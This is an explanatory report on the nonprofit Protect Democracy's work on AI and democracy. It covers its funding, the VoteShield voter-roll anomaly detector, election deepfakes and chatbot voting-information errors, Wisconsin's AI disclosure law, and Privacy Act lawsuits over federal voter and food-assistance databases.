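# Protect Democracy's work on AI, deepfakes and authoritarian uses of technology

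## The organisation and its approach to AI

Protect Democracy is an American nonprofit whose stated aim is to stop the United States from declining into a more authoritarian form of government. It sues federal agencies, promotes legislation, publishes research and builds software for election officials. It first used artificial intelligence in a system for spotting unexplained changes to voter rolls, and later began working on AI policy and litigation.

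Three lawyers, Ian Bassin, Justin Florence and Emily Loeb, founded the organisation. Bassin and Florence had both served in the White House Counsel's office, according to Protect Democracy's *Our Board*. The MacArthur Foundation's fellow profile, *Ian Bassin*, dates the founding to 2016, while its grant record, *Protect Democracy Project*, gives 2017. Tax filings partly explain the difference. Protect Democracy United (2025), the smaller of the group's two legal entities, gave 2016 as its year of formation, and the larger entity's first accounts cover a fiscal year that ended in June 2017. The founders probably set the group up in late 2016, around the time of the November presidential election, and began its work in earnest early the next year.

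The larger entity, Protect Democracy Project, is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts and it may not campaign for or against candidates. Protect Democracy United is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation, which may lobby more. ProPublica's *Protect Democracy Project*, a compilation of tax data, shows the charity's revenue rising from $7.0 million in 2018 to $55.5 million in 2024. The charity spent $34.4 million in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $93.1 million. Protect Democracy United spent $5.5 million that year, including about $2.0 million on grants.

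Almost all of the organisation's money comes from contributions. Grantable's *Protect Democracy Project*, which draws on funders' tax filings, counts 118 grantmakers between 2022 and 2025. The largest, at $16.9 million, is Vanguard Charitable, which passes on gifts from individual donors whom the filings do not identify. The Popplestone Foundation gave $10 million and the Hewlett Foundation $4 million. In 2025 the MacArthur Foundation committed $10 million over three years. Much of this is general support, so it is hard to tell from the filings how much goes to work on AI.

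A good part of the group's work is litigation, where two legal terms recur. Standing is the requirement that anyone suing in a US federal court show a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Preliminary relief is a court order that suspends or compels an action while a case is undecided, and a plaintiff who obtains it may still lose the case.

Protect Democracy calls itself nonpartisan and cross-ideological, and its board page describes its cause as one that "transcends party and ideology". The conservative writer Fred Lucas called it a "left-of-center litigation group" in *Free Speech Clash* (2026), an article for the Daily Signal. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, describes it as an organisation created to oppose Donald Trump's policies, and cites its lawsuit alleging that Trump's 2016 campaign conspired with Russia and WikiLeaks. A federal court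 in Virginia dismissed all of the group's claims in that case. The two descriptions can both be true, since a group can decline to back any party and still direct most of its lawsuits at one president. Bassin served in the Obama White House, which supports the critics' reading, but the group's closest documented partner on voter rolls is Iowa's Republican secretary of state, Paul Pate, which supports the group's description of itself. Its recent federal lawsuits over data and AI are all against the Trump administration, which was the only administration in office at the time.

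### Three dangers, and a use for AI in each

Protect Democracy sorts the effects of AI on democracy into three areas and sees both a danger and a benefit in each. The first is surveillance. Governments used to need people to read files and watch footage, which limited how many citizens they could follow. AI can process enormous amounts of information almost at once, so governments can use facial recognition or monitor a particular community's communications on a much larger scale. The benefit is in defence, where similar techniques can find weaknesses in critical systems and help protect privacy.

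The second area is information. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Synthetic content is a broader category that covers any text, images, audio or video that software has made or materially altered, whether or not it deceives anyone. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, audio or video showing a person saying or doing something they did not. Protect Democracy expects authoritarian actors to use all of this to swamp public debate with easily produced material, some of it false and some merely noise. In remarks that Protect Democracy reproduces, Quinn Raymond, who co-founded its voter-roll project, described the electoral threat as one of scale. He said the dirty tricks are old but now take less skill and look more convincing.

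Protect Democracy also makes the less familiar argument that as people come to rely on chatbots and AI-written search summaries, whoever controls those systems gains influence over what the public learns, and the systems become a target for censorship. It thinks the gravest result may be the loss of the shared reality that self-government depends on. The benefits it sees in AI are faster fact-checking, better tools for the staff who moderate online platforms, and software that finds common ground in large volumes of public comment.

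The third danger lies inside government, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A leader who wants to carry out a repressive programme cannot do it with a single order. Procedures stand in the way, and a long chain of officials has to do the work.
2. Those procedures and officials offer some resistance, because they slow the programme down and expose it to view, and because the leader has to compel people who may be unwilling.
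3. A government can dismiss the officials and drop the procedures as inefficient, on the pretext that AI can replace them.
4. The next repressive order then meets less resistance, even though nobody has repealed the laws that forbid it.

The argument assumes that officials sometimes refuse or delay unlawful orders, a protection Protect Democracy concedes is "far from a fail safe", and that courts and legislators would allow the dismissals. The third step needs only a pretext, but the fourth needs software that can do the officials' work. Without it, the leader has a broken agency and no working instrument of repression. The argument also assumes that the AI, and the company behind it, will comply where a civil servant might not. That is open to doubt. Protect Democracy itself has campaigned for Anthropic, a developer of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), in a dispute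 with the Pentagon over uses of its technology that the company would not accept. If suppliers can hold to such limits, private companies would replace some of the resistance lost in government, but without the procedures that bind officials.

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, takes the same worry further, arguing that AI could also automate violence and that replacing human labour could leave civil society with less power to resist. Protect Democracy's version is narrower because it depends only on a smaller civil service. Its remedy, also narrower, is to give officials AI tools that help them digest information and reach careful judgments, while leaving them the decisions and the power to refuse.

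### The AI for Democracy Action Lab

The organisation now groups this work under a programme called the AI for Democracy Action Lab, or AI-DAL. Its description of the lab gives no launch date, director or dedicated funder. *Engineering Manager (Elections & AI for Democracy Action Lab)*, a Protect Democracy recruitment notice that was online in May 2026, called the lab "new" and referred to its first year, which suggests that it started between the middle of 2025 and early 2026. Protect Democracy lists Nicole Schneidman, who previously managed community product partnerships at Facebook, as head of its technology and data governance team, and the lab's policy work falls within that field.

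AI-DAL has two lines of work. It aims to find promising civic uses of AI with state and local governments and other nonprofits, and to speed their development. It also develops policy and advises regulators and technology companies. Protect Democracy's *Tech Policy Strategist (AI for Democracy Action Lab)*, another notice from 2026, lists the priorities: domestic mass surveillance and the pooling of personal data, the defence of election systems against AI-assisted attacks, and provenance for synthetic content, meaning ways to trace its origin. The programme also includes lawsuits. Protect Democracy's *Tech Counsel (AI for Democracy Action Lab)* advertises for attorneys to work on "creative impact litigation", meaning cases chosen for their effect beyond the parties.

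Most of the results that the organisation lists for the lab predate it. These include a 2023 analysis of AI and elections, recommendations to AI platforms for 2024, and a 2024 Wisconsin law on AI in political advertising. Two lawsuits are more recent, one over food-assistance data and the other over visas for technology researchers. The only software on the list, VoteShield, dates from 2017. So far, AI-DAL is better understood as a new structure for existing work, with money for more staff, than as a source of new tools.

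In *Technology, data & democracy*, Protect Democracy asks for AI laws that anticipate abuse and respect the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Fourth Amendment supports limits on what the government may do with personal data, but the First restricts how far a legislature can go in banning false or misleading content.

The organisation's published priorities do not mention federal preemption, the displacement of state AI laws by federal law, which has been among the most contested questions in American AI policy. In May 2025 more than a hundred organisations signed a letter to Congress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws (2025)*, against a proposed ten-year bar on enforcing state and local AI laws. The Brennan Center for Justice and the Center for Democracy & Technology signed it, but Protect Democracy did not.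 This is weak evidence of its position, since groups don't sign joint letters for many reasons. Protect Democracy also holds up a Wisconsin statute as a model for other states, so it has an obvious interest in states keeping the power to legislate.

### VoteShield

VoteShield is the group's main example of using AI for democratic purposes, and its staff have described how it works in some detail. Raymond and colleagues began it after the disclosure of Russian intrusions into American election systems in 2016. According to Protect Democracy's *VoteShield and BallotShield* (2021), the election security experts the group consulted all named the same fear, that someone would break into a state's voter registration database. An intruder who altered addresses there could cause confusion at polling places or send postal ballots to the wrong homes without touching a voting machine.

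State voter files are public and generally hold each voter's name, address, age, party, registration status and record of participation. *Anomaly Detection and Automated Labeling for Voter Registration File Changes* (Royston, Greenberg and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using Iowa's file. Software compares each new copy of the file with the previous one and sorts the differences into seven types: changes of address, name or party, new registrations, removals, activations and deactivations. (An inactive voter can still vote, but officials may later remove the record.) For each type, the software builds a table of the number of changes per day per 1,000 voters, with one row per county and one column per period.

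The obvious way to find trouble in such a table is to compare each county with its own past. This mostly turns up routine events, such as the weeks in which counties process returned postcards. Comparing each county with all the others over about five weeks worked better. The score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the county's rate of change, μ the average across all counties in that window, and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rates usually spread. A surge that happens everywhere raises the average and so produces low scores, while a surge in one county stands out. Another method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the whole table with a handful of recurring patterns and flags the cells that most exceed what those patterns predict.

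To compare the methods, the team artificially changed 1% of the cells, ranked the table with each method, and counted how many of the top 20 cells were among those altered. They repeated this with changes of increasing size and combined the results into one score, where higher is better. For deactivations, the comparison across counties scored 0.72, factorisation 0.38, and the comparison with a county's own past 0.03. The best detector for this type of change was therefore a formula from introductory statistics, which is far simpler than generative AI. Royston and colleagues took the test as a rough check that the methods recommend sensible cases for review, not as proof that they detect real anomalies.

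A second component relies more on machine learning. It uses features such as age, voting history and earlier record changes to guess why a group of voters became inactive. The team labelled 184 groups by hand, checked the labels with the Iowa secretary of state's office, and held back a fifth of the groups for testing. The classifier was right for 89.2% of the test groups, but there were only about 37 of them. Since 99 of the 184 groups had the same label, always guessing that label would have been right a little over half the time.

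In a real case from Iowa, four counties misunderstood a mailing about a school board election in mid-2019 and deactivated several hundred voters by mistake. VoteShield detected the errors, and the counties corrected them within a few weeks. When the team later ran the anomaly detectors over two and a half years of data, the better ones ranked the four mistakes near the top of more than 14,000 entries. The classifier, however, attributed all four to an ordinary change-of-address mailing, with probabilities between 0.952 and 0.995. Royston and colleagues replied that such mailings normally run statewide, so four isolated counties would soon look suspicious. But they had also proposed treating a change as less suspicious when the classifier confidently matched it to a known cause. Applied on its own, that rule would have played down these errors, which are the kind the system is meant to find.

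VoteShield's analysts and the election officials who use the software review each anomaly and make the final judgment. If the analysts cannot explain an anomaly as normal maintenance, they alert the state or county. Protect Democracy stresses that an anomaly is not necessarily evidence of an improper change. Raymond told Government Technology that the software works on public records and cannot alter them. Election officials pay nothing for it, according to Governing's *Election Tech Monitors Voter Records, Helps Secure Midterms*.

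Protect Democracy says that in 2020 VoteShield "successfully protected" registration databases in 19 states. The evidence supports monitoring, but the organisation describes no attack that the system stopped. In its most striking example, an unnamed swing state had improperly made tens of thousands of voters inactive. Nearly 100,000 voters regained active status and received ballots, and 31% of them voted. But the organisation says the secretary of state told VoteShield about the problem, and VoteShield's role was to verify the repair. The evidence for BallotShield, a companion product that tracks postal ballots, is more direct. It showed that one large jurisdiction was processing ballot applications slowly, and after the state sent help, a backlog of more than 10,000 unmailed ballots fell almost to zero.

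VoteShield's accumulated records are also used for research. In *The Inaccuracy of the Supplemental Process in Identifying Movers*, Swift and Loving, who both work for VoteShield, used changes to more than 35.5 million registrations to study states that send confirmation cards to people who have not voted recently, a practice the Supreme Court upheld in 2018. The data thus help detect errors and inform a dispute over how states should clean their rolls.

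Neither the 2021 paper nor the organisation's account of the 2020 election gives an error rate from live use. The team could hardly have measured how many cases it missed, because it knew of only a few mistaken deactivations and no malicious changes. But it could have counted false alarms, since analysts review every anomaly. A tally of those that turned out to be routine maintenance would help election officials estimate how much of their time an alert is likely to take.

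## Deepfakes and other AI-generated content in elections

Apart from VoteShield, which looks for damage to voter records, Protect Democracy's work on AI and elections mostly concerns what voters see and hear. That work starts from a paper published a year before the 2024 presidential election. *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023) forecast that generative AI would escalate existing threats to elections but was unlikely to create new kinds. Since 2020, models had become much better at producing realistic content, and far more people could use them. Some of those people used open-source models, which anyone can modify and which are not subject to the rules that a company such as OpenAI sets for its own service.

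Protect Democracy gave the example of a Twitter user who claimed, during the 2019 race for governor of Kentucky, to have shredded a box of Republican ballots. (The group misdates the race to 2018.) The claim spread widely and fed mistrust of the result, but its effect was limited. It came without a picture, but by late 2023 a troll could have made a convincing one in a few minutes with free tools.

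### The forecast

Protect Democracy expected AI to do most harm where it made a proven method of interference faster, larger or more convincing. Election offices were vulnerable because they were short of money and already struggling with floods of public records requests, some of which had contributed to baseless allegations of fraud. AI could write an unlimited number of these requests. The small group of persuadable voters in a few swing states was also vulnerable. People had used robocalls to keep marginalised communities from voting before, and a cloned voice could now make such calls seem to come from a trusted local leader. After the vote, someone could forge tabulation records or alter surveillance footage of ballot drop boxes.

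The forecast also covered the conditions in which fakes would circulate. Audiences had scattered across new platforms, short videos were harder to analyse than text, and technology companies had laid off many of the staff who dealt with harmful content. Russia, Iran and China had reasons to interfere because the election would affect American policy on Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The group also warned of the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains when fakes are so common that voters will believe a real recording is fake. It gave less weight to the scenario most people had in mind, a deepfake released in the last days of a campaign to swing the result.

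The central claim is hard to test because Protect Democracy never said how much amplification it expected, so anything from one AI robocall to ten thousand would confirm it. The particular mechanisms are easier to check.

### How it held up

Within three months, one of the scenarios Protect Democracy had imagined occurred, except that the calls imitated a president instead of a local leader. On the eve of New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice told voters to "save your vote" for the general election. The Brennan Center (2024) described this as the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter Americans from voting. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

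The forecast was less accurate about scale. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, written before the November vote, reports a search of two sets of corrections for AI-related terms. The terms appeared in a little over 1% of more than 300,000 Community Notes, which users of X write to add context to misleading posts, and in 6% of about 1,300 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated false. Both figures are probably too low, since neither group can check everything, but they don't suggest a very large volume of AI-generated content. For *Promise and Peril*, Jackson and Harper (2025) interviewed 20 political consultants, AI vendors and others in late 2024. They concluded that many of the predicted threats had not appeared in large volumes and that AI had not changed the outcome of any US election. Twenty interviews are weak evidence for a claim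 about outcomes, but a much larger body of research on persuasion points to the same conclusion.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, based their case against the alarm on that research. They cited an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly. They argued that if professional campaigns with billions of dollars can barely move voters, cheaply made fakes are unlikely to do better. The fakes must also find an audience among people who are already overloaded with information and have settled views on whom to trust. Simon and Altay thought politicians' own willingness to lie had mattered far more in 2024. They added that the focus on AI draws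 attention away from larger dangers, such as the disenfranchisement of voters, the intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists, and that the alarm may itself lower trust in democracy.

Protect Democracy can accept much of this. It had asked readers to keep AI in perspective, and its VoteShield targets disenfranchisement. It disagrees with Simon and Altay mainly over what counts as harm. Their experiments measured mostly whether messages change minds or motivate people to vote, but a voter who believes a false polling date can lose her vote without changing her political views. Their point about reaching an audience does apply to such tricks. It is also unclear how far results for advertisements apply to conversations with chatbots. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the models persuade because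 they produce facts, or claims that look like facts, and explain them well.

Counts of fakes also miss the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from dismissing real evidence as fake. During Argentina's 2023 presidential campaign, recordings surfaced in which a man in line to become economy minister seemed to offer government jobs for sex. His party dismissed them as fabrications, possibly made with AI. Nobody had established whether they were fake when Brookings published its study. Slovakia's election that year included something close to the kind of last-minute deepfake that Protect Democracy had played down. Two days before the vote, audio that bore signs of AI generation seemed to show a party leader discussing how to rig it. A legally required 48-hour campaign silence then slowed the rebuttal. American campaigns face no such requirement.

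The forecast treated campaigns mainly as potential victims of deepfakes, who should sign their communications digitally, and barely covered candidates as makers of them. Jackson and Harper found that most misuse in 2024 did not come from campaigns, but warned that this restraint might not last. By the 2026 midterms, it had weakened. Wisconsin Public Radio's *AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin's Most Competitive Congressional Race* (2026) describes a video from Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, in which a figure closely resembling his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, orders "peasants" to vote for her. His campaign called it satire and pointed to a disclaimer directly below it. In Republican primaries in Tennessee and Kentucky, candidates and outside groups attacked each other with AI-generated scenes and, according to local reporting, did not disclose them, although both states require disclosure.

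### Requests to AI companies

Eight months before the 2024 election, Protect Democracy's *The Shortlist* (Schneidman, 2024) proposed four measures each for social media, messaging and generative AI companies. Schneidman aimed to slow the mass production and distribution of fakes without censoring anyone. For example, she suggested that social media and messaging services limit how often an account could forward or share content. She did not ask companies to ban broad categories of content or expect them to catch every fake.

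Schneidman recommended that AI companies have properly staffed election teams in place from six months before the vote until Inauguration Day. These teams will face situations nobody planned for, and they lose time if it is unclear who decides. She left each company to decide how much staffing was adequate, based on an audit of how people might use its products. Companies differ enough to justify that, but it gives outsiders no standard for judging whether a company complied.

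Schneidman also wanted explicit election rules in the terms for business customers and for the programming interfaces they use to build on a model, since abuse there can produce deceptive content in bulk. The rules would forbid intimidating voters or officials and spreading falsehoods about election laws and procedures. A general ban on "harmful" uses leaves it unclear whether these count. Protect Democracy's web edition of *The Shortlist* (2024) noted that most AI companies had no such rules, but that the image generator Midjourney already prohibited attempts to influence the outcome of an election, a broader ban than Schneidman proposed. A company can enforce its rules only on its own models. Jackson and Harper report that OpenAI suspended chatbots imitating two presidential candidates, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and that Kennedy's came back after switching to another company's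 model.

To help people recognise synthetic images, audio and video, Schneidman asked for two kinds of marking and a campaign to teach the public what the marks mean. One kind would be visible to the viewer, such as a label. The other would be readable by software, such as an invisible watermark or signed metadata (information about a file's origin, stored inside it), because bad actors can easily get around a visible mark. Google already barred users from passing off generated content as human work, and a group of technology companies had made provenance a goal of an accord they signed in February 2024, but these were promises more than working systems. Brookings pointed out that even a working system has gaps, since a screenshot can strip out the metadata, and people may take a fake for real because it comes from a model whose maker does not mark its output.

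The remaining request was for chatbots to give accurate voting information by sending people to official sources on when, where and how to vote, and to refuse questions they cannot answer reliably. The 2023 forecast covered only deliberate interference, while this request also addresses unintentional harm, such as a chatbot sending a voter to the polls on the wrong day.

Companies met part of this request. Two months before *The Shortlist*, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would direct questions about voting procedure to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. For the midterms, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* promised voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. But the industry moved away from the request on refusals. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September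 that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more willing to answer questions about the midterms, and that a new study had found nearly a third of their voting answers incomplete or outdated.

Later tests counted outright errors. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, drew on 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 closely contested races. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Error rates varied more by product than by question. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one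 in ten of ChatGPT's. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for NPR, included the companies' replies. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface. If so, Anthropic's objection is much weaker, and other businesses build products on the developer interface anyway. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

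Partnerships with suppliers of reliable data have not solved the problem. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of the Washington Post tested six chatbots using addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that was not on the ballot, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office, even though both chatbots' companies had such partnerships. The States United Democracy Center found in 2026 tests that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Schneidman had asked for these referrals two years earlier.

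### Wisconsin's disclosure law

Protect Democracy's main legislative success in this field is Assembly Bill 664, which became *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (Wisconsin State Legislature, 2024). The act requires labels on certain political advertisements that contain AI-generated sound or video. It took effect on 23 March 2024 according to an official memo, *Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence Used in Political Advertising* (Hurley, 2024), though Protect Democracy's website gives the date as November 2024.

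The group was one of several supporters of the bill, which fifteen Republicans and nine Democrats had introduced in the Assembly. State of Wisconsin's *Legislative Efforts*, a lobbying register, lists Protect Democracy United as supporting the bill from 4 December 2023, nearly a month after its referral to committee. The group reported four of the 66 hours that all organisations spent on the bill, while the state's broadcasters reported 26. Wisconsin State Legislature's *Record of Committee Proceedings* lists Edgar Lin of the group among three people who appeared for the bill at its January 2024 hearing, alongside two legislators. Nobody appeared against it, and the committee approved it 8–0.

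The act covers audio and video communications that someone pays for with a political contribution or disbursement, so it reaches candidates, parties and outside groups. The communication must urge a vote for or against a candidate, take a side in a referendum, or discuss political or social issues in order to influence an election. Generative AI must have "substantially produced" at least part of the audio or video. The wording of the label depends on what is synthetic:

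| Type of advertisement | Required words | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | "Contains content generated by AI." | At the beginning and the end |
| Video, only the pictures synthetic | "This video content generated by AI" | On screen throughout each synthetic portion |
| Video, only the sound synthetic | "This audio content generated by AI" | On screen throughout each synthetic portion |
| Video, both synthetic | "This content generated by AI" | On screen throughout each synthetic portion |

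Suppose a state senate candidate pays for a 30-second television advertisement urging people to vote against her opponent. For eight seconds, it shows an AI-generated video of him asleep at his desk while a human narrator speaks. The advertisement must display "This video content generated by AI" throughout those eight seconds. If the passage also uses an AI clone of his voice, the label must read "This content generated by AI". Her campaign faces a penalty of up to $1,000 if she omits the label on purpose, but none for an honest mistake. The station that carried the advertisement faces no penalty in either case. With the label, she may run the advertisement as often as she likes, although other laws still apply, including the state's ban on false statements about candidates. The label discloses that AI made the video, but not that he never fell asleep, and it is also required for harmless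 AI-generated footage, such as a sunset.

The act does not apply to text, and the Wisconsin law firm Stafford Rosenbaum reads it as excluding deepfake photographs too, in *Wisconsin's New Regulation of AI and Deepfakes in Political Communications*. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the disclosure rule does not cover social media content, and an ordinary unpaid post does seem to fall outside it. But the code published by the Wisconsin State Legislature exempts social media only from the separate requirement to state who paid for a communication, so on a plain reading, a paid video advertisement on a social network still needs the AI label.

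Both of the complaints that have drawn attention concern still images, where the act is weakest. In February 2025 Susan Crawford, a candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, objected to a television advertisement by her opponent, Brad Schimel, that showed her with closed lips, though she was smiling broadly in a nearly identical photograph. Schimel's campaign said that it had edited the image but had not used AI, according to AP's *Altered image of Wisconsin Supreme Court candidate in new ad*. If that is true, the act does not apply, however misleading the picture. The state Ethics Commission found the allegations sufficient to consider, which is not a finding that Schimel broke the law. Crawford's campaign said the complaint was probably the first under the act in *Ethics Complaint Over Manipulated Images In Schimel Ad To Move Forward* (2025).

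The other complaint came in October 2026, when a resident of Eau Claire accused Van Orden of using an unlabelled deepfake image of Cooke in an advertisement for a debate. Redman (2026) reported in *Ethics Complaint Filed Over Rep. Van Orden's Use of AI* that Van Orden's spokeswoman called the complaint a "cheap publicity stunt". The commission may also have to consider whether the act can bind a candidate for Congress, since federal law overrides many state rules on financing federal campaigns.

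### Labels, bans and the courts

Protect Democracy favors Wisconsin's act in large part because it is modest. In *Three reasons Wisconsin's approach to AI is a model for other states*, the group conceded that mandatory labels raise First Amendment questions, but considered them fewer and less serious than those raised by even a narrow ban. A label adds information and leaves the speech in place, while a ban requires officials or judges to decide which political messages are too deceptive to allow, often in the middle of a campaign. Supreme Court precedent broadly supports the distinction. In *Citizens United* (2010), the court upheld disclaimers on political advertisements while striking down limits on corporate spending, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

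Label requirements can still be challenged. One of the bill's sponsors, State Rep. Clinton Anderson, called it content-neutral, but it applies only to political messages and dictates the words that speakers must add, so a court might well disagree. A label can also ruin a joke. The phrase "substantially produced" is vague now that ordinary editing software includes AI. Peter Loge, who directs a project on political ethics at George Washington University, asked how lawmakers could decide how much AI is too much.

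By August 2026, 28 states had disclosure laws and three had some kind of ban, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. California had tried to go further with a 2024 law that let people sue over materially deceptive election content and exempted parody only if it was labeled. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement with an imitation of her voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In October 2024 a federal judge preliminarily blocked most of it, reasoning that California could answer false speech with more speech and had not chosen the least restrictive means. The exemption for labeled parody did not change the outcome, because the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video and would have filled the screen in Kohls's. The judge left in place a narrower rule for audio that required a spoken disclosure, much like Wisconsin's. In August 2025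 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread some deepfakes shortly before an election with the intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator sued there too, and in January 2025 a federal judge refused them preliminary relief. She found that Kohls lacked standing, because the law did not cover his obvious parodies, and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. She therefore left the ban in place without ruling on whether the First Amendment allows it.

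## Lawsuits over federal databases of personal information

Protect Democracy lists surveillance as one of three dangers of AI and has responded mainly by suing over data. Agencies collect records for separate purposes, such as paying benefits, issuing passports and running elections. Once those records are joined and searched with software, they can be used to watch the people they describe. For example, a food-assistance file shows where a family lives and that its income is low, and a voter file can show which party each adult belongs to. If both contain Social Security numbers, an analyst can match them and list every benefit recipient in a district who belongs to a particular party.

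The matching does not require AI, since ordinary database software can join two files that share an identifier. AI adds more at the next stage, when records are too messy to match exactly, or when an agency wants to find patterns across millions of people instead of looking up one. Protect Democracy tries to keep agencies from pooling the data at all, which would limit later uses whatever the software. (It runs software over voter files itself, through VoteShield, but uses the public versions, which leave out Social Security numbers.)

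### The Privacy Act

These suits rely mainly on the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed to stop federal agencies from building national data banks. Legislators wanted to make it impossible to assemble "a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen", according to the legislative history quoted in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

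The act forbids an agency to disclose a record about someone, even to another agency, without that person's written consent. The most important exception here is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that sets up a new system of records, or wants to use an existing one in a new way, must publish a notice at least 30 days beforehand and let the public comment. The notice must explain what the system contains, how the agency will use it, and how people can see and correct their records. Under guidance from the White House budget office, merging two systems also requires a new notice. Agencies must also keep their records accurate and up to date.

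The group's lawyers also rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are unlawful or poorly reasoned. For Social Security data, they also cite stricter limits in the Social Security Act.

### Food-assistance records

The earliest of the three suits concerned the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. The states run SNAP and hold its records. The Department of Agriculture demanded that states and outside vendors hand over personal data on tens of millions of recipients. Protect Democracy and its partners sued in July 2025 to enforce existing privacy protections, according to Protect Democracy's *Technology, Data & Democracy*.

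The department said it wanted the records to verify eligibility and find fraud. That is a reasonable aim for the agency that pays for the benefits, and a state cannot easily tell from its own files whether someone is also enrolled elsewhere. Protect Democracy objects that the federal government, once it has the records, could use them for many other purposes.

After the filing, the administration agreed to pause the demand. Protect Democracy describes this as backing off, but the pause was not a court ruling, and the department later published a notice for a national SNAP database and renewed the demand. Suits over missing notices are generally weak in this respect, because an agency can publish the notice and try again, and its opponents must then show that the use itself is unlawful.

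Protect Democracy called the department's demand for SNAP records part of an effort to build a "panopticon", after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. It also wrote of a single "AI-enabled" database, but named no AI system that the department had used or planned to use on the records. The demand is well established, but the use of AI is the group's prediction.

### The Justice Department's voter database

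Common Cause, a nonprofit that works on voting and elections, sued the Justice Department on 21 April 2026, together with its education fund and four of its members. Their lawyers come from Protect Democracy, the American Civil Liberties Union, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and a Harvard Law School clinic. The department had asked nearly every state for its complete voter registration list, including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in another case. *Voting rights groups sue DOJ to block national voter surveil-and-purge database* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's announcement of the suit, said the demand went to all 50 states, while the later ruling put the number at 49 states and the District of Columbia.

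At least 18 states handed over their voter lists. Rivas (2026), in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*, draws on the ruling to describe what happened to them. (Rivas writes for Democracy Docket, a news site founded by the Democratic election lawyer Marc Elias.) The Justice Department passed the lists to the Department of Homeland Security, which checked each voter's citizenship in a system called SAVE. Participating states agreed that if the Justice Department flagged voters as possibly ineligible, they would remove those voters within 45 days and send back an updated list. The Justice Department also arranged to share the files with Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of the immigration agency ICE.

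Agencies originally used SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) to check, one person at a time, whether someone born abroad qualified for certain public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security made bulk checks possible and linked the system to Social Security data, according to OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026).

The plaintiffs argued that no statute authorised the programme, that it took over work the Constitution leaves to the states, and that the disclosures broke privacy law. They asked the court to stop the programme and order the data deleted, according to Clearinghouse's neutral case summary, *Common Cause v. Department of Justice*.

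Federal officials said they needed the lists to make sure states followed federal law on maintaining voter rolls, Smyth (2026) reports in *Federal judge dismisses Justice Department lawsuit seeking detailed voter data from Maryland*. The Justice Department relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1960 and two later election laws. A spokesman for U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs SAVE, also defended the system, calling it "the definitive tool" for verifying voters' citizenship, according to The Daily Signal's *Court Allows Federal Citizenship System to Verify Legal Voters for Now*.

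The government has a legitimate interest in checking voters' citizenship, because noncitizens may not vote in federal elections. But audits have found that they very rarely do, according to NPR's *The Trump administration still aims to make state citizenship lists*, so even a mass check with a low error rate can flag mostly citizens. Suppose a list of a million voters includes 100 noncitizens, and a check catches all of them but also wrongly flags one citizen in every thousand. Of the roughly 1,100 people flagged, about 1,000, or nine in ten, would be citizens. These numbers are invented, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center cites press reports of SAVE error rates as high as 81% in some localities. That figure is plausible if it means the share of flagged voters who turned out to be citizens.

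On 9 October 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs on the merits. She found that none of the three statutes authorised the programme and that the department had not adequately considered the risk of mistaking citizens for noncitizens. She wrote that the policy "has removed United States citizens from the voter rolls". She cancelled the policy itself, which also barred the department from using the lists it already had for the programme. States may still use SAVE to maintain their own rolls, so her ruling leaves room for the eligibility checks the government says it wants.

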